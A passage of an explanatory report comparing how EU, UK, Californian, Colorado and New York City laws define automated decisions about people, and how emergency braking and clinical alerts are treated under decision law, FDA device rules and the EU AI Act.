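The same issue arose in the dispute over the off-switch. ASC, a group of vehicle-safety suppliers, told NHTSA that emergency braking only assists drivers, who have the main responsibility for driving and should therefore be able to turn it off. NHTSA rejected both the description and the conclusion. But ASC was right to connect responsibility with control. If regulators deny drivers an off-switch, it is harder to justify blaming a driver when the car brakes for a shadow and the vehicle behind runs into it. The manufacturer chose when the car would brake, so it should answer for the mistake.

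## When does the law treat a decision about a person as automated?

Most laws on automated decisions apply only if the decision is important enough to the person it concerns and a machine contributed enough to it. Lawmakers broadly agree on which decisions are important enough, and most of these laws cover jobs, loans and homes, but they disagree much more about how much the machine must contribute. In the European Union, a decision is automated only if no person played a real part in it. In Colorado, from January 2027, a decision may qualify if a manager looked at a score before making it. Because of such differences, an employer may owe a rejected job applicant an explanation in Denver but not in San Francisco.

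If a decision counts as automated, the person it affects may be entitled to notice, an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data, or human review. Otherwise these rights don't arise, even if software shaped the decision.

### Is the decision important enough?

Some lawmakers list the areas of life that count, and others describe the effect that a decision must have.

California and Colorado list the kinds of decisions they cover. Both lists include financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and health care (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's also includes insurance, essential government services and public benefits. New York City's Local Law 144 covers only hiring and promotion.

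Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a decision that "produces legal effects" for a person or "similarly significantly affects" them. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling a contract, refusing a benefit or denying entry to a country. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities look at whether the decision seriously affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the effect lasts, and whether the decision leads to exclusion or discrimination. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples, an online credit application refused automatically and recruitment without human intervention. The United Kingdom has kept the phrase "similarly significant".

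A list is easier to apply, but it misses some cases. Suppose a ride-hailing company's software closes a driver's account. Losing an income is clearly a significant effect, so the GDPR's wording covers the closure. California's list includes independent contracting, which covers most such drivers. But the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) limits employment to work that creates or may create "an employer-employee relationship", so it probably doesn't cover a self-employed driver.

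The laws also differ on prices and terms. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (draft, August 2026) give the example of a landlord whose software sets a tenant's deposit at $2,500, when others have paid as little as $1,500 for a flat of the same size. Colorado's law covers worse terms if they are reasonably likely to limit or delay a person's access to housing. California's rules cover only the "provision or denial" of housing, so a tenant who gets the flat but pays more has a much weaker claim.

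Colorado also excludes decisions it considers routine, such as scheduling, sorting customer-service requests and choosing which advertisements to show. The exclusion doesn't apply if the decision materially influences somebody's access to one of the listed areas. For example, it covers call-centre software that decides which agent answers a call, but not software that decides whose insurance claim gets attention.

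### Did the machine contribute enough?

The table runs roughly from the narrowest test to the broadest.

| Law | Operative words | What keeps a decision outside the law |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | A person who has real influence on the result |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "no meaningful human involvement" | Meaningful human involvement |
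| California: ADMT rules | "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" | A reviewer who meets three conditions |
| New York City: Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | Other criteria that count at least as much as the score |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | "non-de minimis factor" that "affects the outcome" | An output that was trivial or made no difference |

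Under the 2018 guidelines, the authorities treat a decision as "solely" automated under the GDPR if an employee routinely applies the machine's output without any actual influence on the result. An organisation therefore cannot escape Article 22 merely by having somebody click "approve". When Article 22 applies, the organisation may use an automated decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

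California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) set a test close to the European one, although the word "substantially" makes it look broader. The rules define substantial replacement of human decision-making as using the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". The 2024 draft from California's privacy agency was much broader, because it also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, meaning that the output is a key factor in it. The agency dropped this provision in 2025 after businesses objected.

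New York City's test depends on the weight that an employer gives to a score. The city's rules list three ways in which a score can "substantially assist or replace" discretion:

- The employer relies on the score alone.
- The employer uses the score with other criteria and gives it more weight than any of them.
- The employer uses the score to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

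An employer might give a software score 40 per cent of the weight in a hiring decision, and an interview and a work sample 30 per cent each. The law applies because the score has more weight than either of the others. If the employer changes the weights to 33 per cent for the score, 34 for the interview and 33 for the work sample, the law no longer applies, though most applicants would get the same result.

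Colorado sets a much lower threshold than New York for how much a score must count. Its statute requires the output to be more than a minimal factor and to affect the outcome, whether by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or by otherwise meaningfully changing how somebody makes the decision. The August draft rules include a sample notice for a job applicant whose automated score had the same weight as the interviewers' scores. That employer would have to give an explanation in Colorado but not in New York, where the law covers a score only if it outweighs the other criteria.

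### When a credit score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the results to lenders. After a lender refused a woman credit on the basis of SCHUFA's information, she asked the bureau what data it held about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its clients chose whom to lend to.

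In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled against the credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that calculating a person's score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. Under the four-stage model of automation, SCHUFA was right, because its software only analysed information and somebody else selected the action.

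The Court's reasoning runs as follows:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning in Article 22, which can include calculating a probability about somebody.
2. SCHUFA calculated the score entirely by machine.
3. The score significantly affected the woman, because, as the German court had found, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.
4. Treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in people's protection. The bureau would owe no explanation because it had not decided, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

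The last step is the most persuasive, because without it two companies could divide a decision between them so that neither had to explain it. A bank employee who confirmed each refusal would have made the duty to explain even easier to avoid.

The ruling doesn't ban credit scores, because the exceptions in Article 22 still apply. It also doesn't specify how strongly a lender must draw on a score for Article 22 to apply. "Almost all cases" was enough in Germany, but the Court set no percentage, so national courts have to examine how each lender behaves. A scoring company's legal duties therefore depend partly on how lenders use its scores, which it may never see.

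A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what a person may learn about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

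### What makes a human reviewer count

In the EU, the UK and California, a real reviewer can take a decision outside the rules altogether, so organisations have a strong interest in what "real" means. California's rules are the most specific. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information;
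- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A human reviewer can fail any of these conditions. A manager who knows only that 82 is a good score may lack understanding, and one who sees only the score has little to analyse. The Polish employment advisers whose managers forbade them to change the category assigned by the software would probably not meet the authority condition.

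The rules do not mention how long a review should take. If a trained reviewer with full authority had only twenty seconds for each job application, the business could still claim that the reviewer analysed the relevant information. To dispute that claim, a regulator would have to argue that nobody can analyse a CV in twenty seconds.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes "meaningful human involvement" the test but doesn't define it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers may also specify by regulation that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count. British organisations may now make most solely automated decisions without first fitting one of the EU's three exceptions, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health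 records. They must still tell the person about the decision, hear their view, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the decision.

Courts have examined companies' claims that people were involved in a decision. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud, and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this review had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or how qualified they were, and the drivers had never spoken to them.

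Colorado's law defines human review more strictly, but applies the definition to reviews that the affected person requests after a bad outcome. Such a review does not exempt the original decision. "Meaningful human review" requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers the available primary evidence, "does not default to the system output", and knows the system's purpose, the data it uses and its weaknesses. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), a law firm briefing, Colorado has "no categorical human-review exception".

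A company has to provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so the right to one is weaker than the definition suggests. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the factors in deciding what is reasonable include the possible harm to the person, the cost, technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses must support its refusal with specific evidence.

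### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a broad law on artificial intelligence in 2024, but it never took effect. It applied to systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. Mondaq's *Understanding The Colorado AI Act* explains that a factor was substantial if it was generated by an AI system, assisted the decision and could change the outcome. Developers and users of these systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by the software.

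The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but legislators postponed it until the end of June. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that, according to Holland & Knight (2026), singled out the act as excessive regulation and directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the act was unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

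Colorado's governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It drops the general duty of care and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. A company must give notice before it uses a covered system. If the outcome is bad for the person, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in it. The person may then ask for a human review and correct wrong facts, but the right to correction doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores.

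The statute left the attorney general to clarify what "materially influence" means, and businesses fought hardest over this part of the rules. His department, the Colorado Department of Law, adopted the final version on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes its central presumption. If software produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person, and the company reviews it "before or during the decision-making process", the output counts as having materially influenced the decision unless the company shows otherwise. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided, including what else they considered, how much time they had and whether they could disagree.

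According to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), an October draft had applied the presumption when a decision-maker saw the output and the decision matched it. In one of the draft's examples, the presumption still applied to a manager who had interviewed every candidate for promotion and read all their files.

Companies may have legal duties under Colorado's new act from 1 January that nobody can yet enforce. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until about 17 December, to ask the court to block the act. Under a court order, the attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. Only the attorney general can bring a case, because the act gives individuals no new right to sue.

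### A manager who agrees 97 times in 100

A company advertises a job and receives 100 applications. Software scores each applicant and recommends 10 for interview. A manager sees the scores and makes the final decisions. She rejects one of the 10 and adds two others, so she follows the software in 97 of 100 cases.

The decision is important enough under all five laws, because it determines who gets a chance at a job. It is harder to judge whether the software contributed enough, and the 97 per cent agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most applicants for a job are rejected, so any two ways of choosing will agree on most of them. If the manager had picked her 11 at random, she would still have agreed with the software about 81 times on average. Her interview rates are more informative, since she interviewed 90 per cent of the applicants the software recommended and about 2 per cent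 of the others.

Even this doesn't establish that she deferred to the software. It might simply be good at finding the people she would have chosen. Two different managers could produce the same figures:

- The *careful manager* reads each application, understands what the score measures, and is free to disagree.
- The *nominal manager* glances at the score and clicks "confirm". She made her three exceptions for people she knew.

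| Law | Careful manager | Nominal manager |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably not automated | Automated |
| UK | Probably not automated | Automated |
| California | Not covered | Covered |
| New York City | Covered only if the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules another conclusion | Covered |
| Colorado | Presumed covered, unless the company proves otherwise | Covered |

The New York and Colorado laws both cover a decision when the manager's review is only nominal, but they differ when her review is careful. New York's law still applies if company policy gives the score more weight than any other criterion. In Colorado, the company's best defence would be a record showing that she reached her own view before she saw the score.

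If an outside company supplied the score, the SCHUFA ruling might also apply in the EU, and a court might then treat the supplier's scoring as the automated decision. An employment contract is a contractual relationship, and a 2 per cent chance without a recommendation is similar to the German banks' "almost all cases". The argument is weaker if the employer calculated the score itself, because the employer can then explain it and there is no gap in legal protection. It fails if the manager really was careful, because a manager can agree with a score without drawing on it.

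The company can find out which kind of manager it has by giving her the same 100 applications without the scores, ideally before she sees the scores. If she agrees with the software 88 times without the scores and 97 times with them, at least nine of her decisions changed when she saw the scores. Some of those changes may reflect her own inconsistency, which the company could estimate by having her review some of the applications again without the scores. None of the five laws requires this test, although its result would be relevant under all of them.

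The 97 per cent also leaves out anyone the manager never saw. Suppose the company had received 400 applications and the software had hidden the 300 with the lowest scores. No person would have considered those 300, so the EU, the UK and California would probably treat their rejections as automated, however carefully the manager read the rest. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes a similar practice that hides no one, in which an employer ranks several hundred applicants and mainly interviews those at the top. The manager could technically still consider an applicant in 250th place.

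The protections for a rejected applicant also vary. In New York, the company must have had the tool independently audited for racial and gender bias within the past year, published a summary of the audit, and told candidates about the tool at least ten business days beforehand, but it doesn't have to explain the result to them. Colorado requires an explanation but no audit. California requires a notice, access to information about how the tool was used, and either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. Zweifel-Keegan notes that a company need not offer the opt-out or the appeal if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This exception could cover many hiring scores.

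### Too many tools, or too many escapes?

Businesses object that a broad test covers ordinary software. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told Colorado officials that the state's threshold was "significantly lower" than California's. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued that the definitions could cover a very broad range of everyday business activity. Colorado exempts calculators, databases, spell-checkers and tools that only summarise or organise information for a person. But recruitment databases commonly sort search results by "best match", which ranks people, and the line between organising and ranking is hard to draw. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the adopted rules count an output as influential if somebody uses it to "filter, organize, or narrow" the information behind a decision.

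Broad coverage adds paperwork, and applicants will learn little from a notice if nearly every employer has to post the same one. Colorado's law also covers non-profits and small organisations, because it has no size limit, whereas California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on the Chamber's behalf that Colorado's officials had published no estimate of the costs. Crenshaw also pointed out that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" doesn't bind him later.

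The strongest complaint concerns cases in which the software and an independent human reviewer reach the same answer. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that witnesses at an October hearing disagreed about these cases. If the reviewer would have decided the same way without the software, it is odd to say that the software affected the outcome. A company that has paid for proper review may also see little reason to continue if the review makes no legal difference.

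Supporters of broad tests reply that a narrow test lets employers avoid the law by only appearing to review decisions. An employer can write a policy that a manager considers every application, and the law may then no longer apply, even though reviewers often defer to software they are free to overrule. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations urged Colorado to strengthen its rules. An applicant who suspects that a review was nominal cannot check, because only the employer knows how long the manager spent on each file.

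New York City has the most experience with such a law, having enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes how 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices that the law requires, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have concluded that the tools' scores did not outweigh their other criteria. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it.

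A later audit by New York State's comptroller suggests that at least some companies were ignoring the law. The city department that enforces it had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants can't see whether an employer used one.

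This evidence doesn't separate the effect of the definition from that of weak enforcement, which alone could explain much of the missing paperwork. A broader law with the same inspectors might have done no better. The evidence does count against any test that the employer applies privately, without a record others can check. Colorado's presumption avoids that weakness because it starts from an easily established fact, that somebody looked at a score, and the employer must prove the rest from records that only the employer has. It seems the better design, provided that the attorney general accepts good evidence of independent judgement, such as a decision recorded before the reviewer saw the score. If he rejects even that, the businesses' complaint about careful reviewers will be justified.

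Colorado may still repeat New York's experience with enforcement. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first year, assuming it needs two fifths of one additional employee. Until 2030, before taking a company to court, the attorney general must generally give it 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. From January 2028, he must report each year how many cases he has brought and how many companies he has given time to comply. Those figures will not include employers that wrongly decided the law did not apply to them. New York's auditors found such employers only by checking the companies themselves.

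## Are emergency braking and clinical alerts decisions about people?

Automatic emergency braking makes life-or-death decisions only in the sense that its output determines what happens, and laws on automated decisions hardly apply to it. A ward alert comes closer to being covered by those laws because it scores a named patient, but a clinician normally decides on the treatment. Both systems fall mainly under product-safety law, which imposes duties on the manufacturer but gives few rights to the people affected.

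### Do machines already make life-or-death decisions?

Some people argue that machines already make life-or-death decisions, and automatic emergency braking is a natural example. The argument runs as follows:

1. The system selects between braking and not braking without anyone's approval.
2. That selection affects who lives.
3. A selection that affects who lives is a life-or-death decision.

It is hard to dispute that the system selects, since each new calculation leads it either to brake or to leave the brakes alone.

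Emergency braking probably also affects who lives, because it prevents many serious crashes and at least some of those would likely have been fatal. PARTS had too few fatal crashes to measure this effect.

Most of the disagreement is over whether such a selection is a decision. One objection is that the engineers made the decision years earlier, when they set the braking threshold, and the car merely carries it out. But the engineers didn't know that this woman would step into this road. The software determined that their rule applied to her. Similarly, a customer can reasonably complain that a computer refused her loan, even if the bank's directors set the minimum credit score.

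When a camera system learns to recognise people from examples, engineers don't write the whole rule it follows. Honda's car did not slow for a mannequin in reflective strips, and presumably nobody at the company intended that. The objection is much stronger as a point about responsibility, because the company should answer for what its car does, whether or not the car "decided" anything.

Many life-or-death decisions don't involve weighing one person against another. A lifeguard who sees one swimmer in trouble has to decide whether to go in, even if nobody else's life is at stake. The objection that an emergency brake doesn't compare the pedestrian's life with the driver's, or take her age into account, therefore shows only that braking isn't triage, which means ranking people by who should get help first. Designers also do some weighing, since a car that brakes earlier protects the person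 in front but exposes the driver behind to more needless stops.

The comparison with a reflex is harder to answer. When a doctor taps a patient's knee and the leg kicks, nobody thinks the patient decided to kick. Emergency braking is more complicated, because the software classifies an object and predicts where it will be. But it can't use information outside its inputs, give reasons, or correct itself when somebody points out a mistake. For example, a car whose designers never thought of kayaks may brake for one overhanging the windscreen, even though the driver knows what it is.

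Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on what "decide" means. The claim is true if a machine decides whenever its output determines what happens in a particular case without anyone's approval, as with automatic brakes. It is false if deciding means weighing reasons and being answerable for the result.

Safety devices have acted on people automatically for decades. Airbags inflate without any input from the occupant, and since the 1980s implanted defibrillators have given electric shocks to restore a patient's heart rhythm, often while the patient is unconscious.

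Emergency braking does not justify giving machines other decisions about who lives, such as which patient gets the last ventilator. The brake "decides" only in the sense that it settles an outcome, whereas choosing between patients calls for judgement. The brake is allowed to act on its own because there is no time to ask a person and braking is nearly always right, and neither is usually true of allocating a ventilator. Calling the brake a mere reflex can also mislead people, because a pedestrian it fails to detect is just as badly hurt.

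The ward alert determines much less. It selects which patients' nurses get a message, but nurses still see the other patients on their rounds and may notice a problem themselves, so the lack of an alert doesn't determine a patient's care.

### Applying the laws on automated decisions

An emergency brake does not grant or deny anyone a job, a loan, a home or anything else on California's and Colorado's lists. Both states also define automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal data, which a radar does not need to measure distance and closing speed.

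The GDPR is a closer fit because it has no list of covered uses. A lawyer could argue that a camera image of a pedestrian is personal data if somebody could identify her from it, that no person takes part in the decision whether to brake, and that being hit by a car affects her significantly. Even if a court accepted all this, it would change little, because the GDPR allows automated decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, and EU law has required emergency braking on all new cars since July 2024.

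The rights in these laws would do little for the pedestrian anyway. Nobody can give her notice before the car brakes, and human review afterwards can't undo a collision. An explanation might help her sue, but other pedestrians would benefit more from a recall that fixed the fault in every car of that model.

A ward alert uses personal data, and both American lists include health care. But most decision laws don't cover the alert, because clinicians choose the treatment. In the EU, the UK and California, it would normally fall outside the law if a clinician examines the patient and is free to disagree with it. California's rules probably don't apply to Stanford's hospital anyway, because they cover only businesses and the hospital is a non-profit.

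This conclusion is consistent with the SCHUFA ruling, which treated a credit score as a decision. The German banks nearly always followed a poor score, whereas nurses in the SCREEN trial left many alerts unacknowledged and treatment changed only modestly.

Colorado's law is the most likely to cover a ward alert. A doctor who sees a score before deciding whether to move a patient to intensive care has used it in a decision about health care, and the state's rules presume that such a score materially influenced the result. The hospital might then owe an explanation to each patient who stayed on the ward, unless an exemption for health-care providers applies. That would be odd, since most of them never needed to move. A hospital could reply that every patient already has access to care and the alert only affects who gets attention first.

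### The last bed, the ambulance and the refused claim

That reply fails when there isn't enough care for everyone. Suppose two patients might need intensive care and one bed is free. The software ranks patients by their risk of getting worse, and the doctor in charge gives the bed to whoever is at the top. These invented figures show the problem:

| | Risk of death on the ward | Risk of death in intensive care | Reduction |
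|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, ranked first | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Patient B, ranked second | 40% | 15% | 25 points |

The expected number of deaths between the two patients is 0.95 if A gets the bed and 0.75 if B does. The software correctly predicted who was in more danger, but the doctor needed to know who would gain more from the bed. A doctor who follows the ranking uses a prediction to choose between people, which the software's designers may not have intended.

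The ranking also denies somebody a bed, so it fits the laws on automated decisions much better than an ordinary alert. In Colorado, the ranking would count as influential unless the hospital proved otherwise. In the EU, the allocation would still be solely automated if a doctor merely followed the ranking. It would fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions, if the doctor considered each patient's chance of benefiting and sometimes chose the second patient on the list.

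Software that ranks emergency calls raises a similar problem, with less time to correct it. A caller given a low priority still gets an ambulance but may wait 25 minutes instead of ten. The dispatcher has perhaps a minute to question the ranking and knows only what the caller has said. Delay can be as harmful as refusal during a cardiac arrest, so a test that covers only outright denials would miss the main danger. Colorado's exclusion for sorting customer-service requests probably wouldn't apply, because the order of the calls affects access to health care. California's rules wouldn't cover a public ambulance service.

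Laws on automated decisions apply most clearly to models that insurers use to refuse payment for treatment, although these are the furthest from the patient's bedside. Such a model uses health records, and a refusal changes what the patient receives under a contract. If no person has real influence on the refusal, Article 22 of the GDPR applies, and the insurer may use health data for it only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The process can take several days, which leaves time for an explanation and an appeal. Under a separate California law, in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary.

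Legislators wrote the laws on decisions about people with a particular case in mind, an organisation rejecting a person's application. Emergency braking and clinical alerts need rules that apply before anyone is in danger, and those rules come mostly from product-safety law.

### When a clinical alert is a medical device in the United States

Vehicle-safety law covers the brake through the standard described earlier, with its track tests, and through investigations and recalls. For clinical software, the main regulator is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose powers depend on whether the software is a medical device. In 2016 Congress took some clinical decision support out of that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four criteria, and software has to meet all of them to be exempt:

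- *Inputs:* it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- *Information:* it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- *Recommendations:* it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
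- *Independent review:* it lets the professional examine the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The independent-review criterion matters most for alerts. The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the reasons for its recommendation. A manufacturer can't solve this by improving the explanation. The FDA adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

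In each pair below, the FDA intends to regulate the software on the right, but does not intend to enforce device rules for the software on the left if it meets the other criteria.

| Left alone | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for chronic back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
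| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to prompt immediate action |

By these examples, Stanford's alert is probably a device, because it predicts an emergency 6 to 18 hours ahead. The FDA also lists two similar products as devices, one that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and one that looks for deterioration in hourly measurements of pulse and blood oxygen. Software that uses hourly readings also fails the inputs criterion, because those readings count as a "pattern". Routine vital signs taken at separate visits generally don't count as one.

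The FDA's reasoning applies better to the sepsis alarm than to the Stanford case. Two nurses with several hours' warning can look at the patient and the chart before anyone changes the treatment. But Epic's score often gives nurses much less warning.

The independent-review criterion resembles the human-involvement tests in decision law, because both exempt software when a person can think independently. But the FDA considers whether the software is designed to allow independent review, not whether a particular nurse examined the reasons. A product could therefore be exempt even at a hospital where everybody follows it without checking.

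#### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, had already excluded time-critical software from the exemption, as Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* explains. Critics thought the guidance went beyond the statute, and they included the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA rejected a petition against the guidance in January 2025, then relaxed some of the same positions a year later (National Law Review, 2026).

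The FDA issued the new version on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, according to Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026), and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The four criteria are the same because they are in the statute, but the FDA now interprets them differently.

Software that names one specific diagnosis or treatment is legally a device, because the FDA interprets the recommendations criterion as requiring more than one option. The most important change in the new policy is that the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for this software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may suggest one antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. This is weaker than an exemption, because the software is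 still a device and the FDA could change its policy.

The FDA also stopped treating urgency as a reason to fail the recommendations criterion. But at a March event for manufacturers, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials confirmed that urgency still counts under the independent review criterion. Software has to meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device, so an urgent alert is still a device. The new policy on single answers doesn't change this, because it covers only failures of the recommendations criterion.

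A doctor treating a mild infection has time to consider why the software suggested a certain antibiotic, but a doctor treating sepsis may not. The same recommendation could therefore be exempt from device rules for one patient but subject to them for another, and the manufacturer would have to specify which patients the software is for.

#### Alerts that hospitals already use

The FDA's guidance is not binding, and it has not prevented hospitals from using alerts that the agency never cleared. In May 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared its product, which it called the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to be cleared. The company's founder, Suchi Saria, had led the development of the TREWS alert. The company claims in its press release that such monitors had "historically sat outside FDA oversight". If Bayesian Health is right about being first, the sepsis model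 that Epic had supplied to hundreds of hospitals by 2021 was running without clearance.

The company has an interest in making its competitors look unregulated, but it gives a good reason for assessing continuous monitors separately. It says that sepsis affects 2 to 4 per cent of hospital patients, and 20 to 40 per cent of those whom a clinician already suspects of having it. With the 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity of the earlier ward example, about 77 per cent of positive results would be correct if 30 per cent of patients had sepsis, but only about 20 per cent would be correct if 3 per cent had it.

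Hospitals also build their own models. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that regulators should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. A hospital can monitor its own model closely and correct it quickly, which supports lighter rules. But the Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model is a reason to require local testing under any such framework.

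### How the EU's AI Act treats brakes, alerts and triage

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can count as high-risk because of the product it is part of or because of how it is used.

The product route applies to AI that is a *safety component* of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, if an outside body must assess the product. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used only for convenience or performance doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

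Emergency braking is clearly a safety component if it uses AI, such as a camera system trained to recognise people. Lane centring is less obvious, but it would also qualify because a failure at motorway speed could kill someone, even if the carmaker described it as a comfort feature.

Most of the Act's duties, however, don't apply directly to vehicles, because the Act lists the EU's vehicle-safety laws in Section B of its first annex. Instead, the EU is to write corresponding requirements into the vehicle laws. This makes sense for brakes, because vehicle regulators already have test tracks and detailed rules on when a driver may interrupt automatic braking. But pedestrians' protection then depends on how soon those regulators add the new requirements. The Omnibus also moved machinery, such as industrial robots, to Section B.

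Medical devices are in Section A, where the Act applies directly. Under EU device law, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment, so most AI ward alerts will be high-risk. The European Commission may remove duties that device law already covers equally well, and has until August 2027 to specify which.

#### Emergency triage and insurance

AI can also qualify as high-risk through a list of uses in the Act's third annex. The list includes AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or triages emergency patients. The ranking for the last intensive-care bed might count as emergency triage, depending on how the hospital uses it. The Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

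Some systems on this list can be exempt from high-risk status if they pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence a decision. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, which includes using personal data to evaluate or predict someone's health. Software that scores patients for triage would therefore be unlikely to qualify.

The list may not cover a private insurer's model for refusing claims. It includes AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, and AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care, but the insurer's model fits neither description. The GDPR would still apply to an automated refusal.

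#### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
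- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together these rules cover most of the EDPS's four conditions for effective oversight, but they do less about reviewers' intentions, which an employer can influence by setting targets that reward speed.

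Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A manufacturer could design for every item on the list and still have no evidence that oversight works if it never measured how often users corrected the system's mistakes.

Oversight measures have to suit the setting. In emergency braking, a driver can't interpret an output and consider overriding it in 0.8 seconds, so vehicle regulators who copied Article 14 word for word would be requiring something drivers can't do. The existing UN rule, which lets a driver interrupt the braking by steering, is a more realistic form of oversight.

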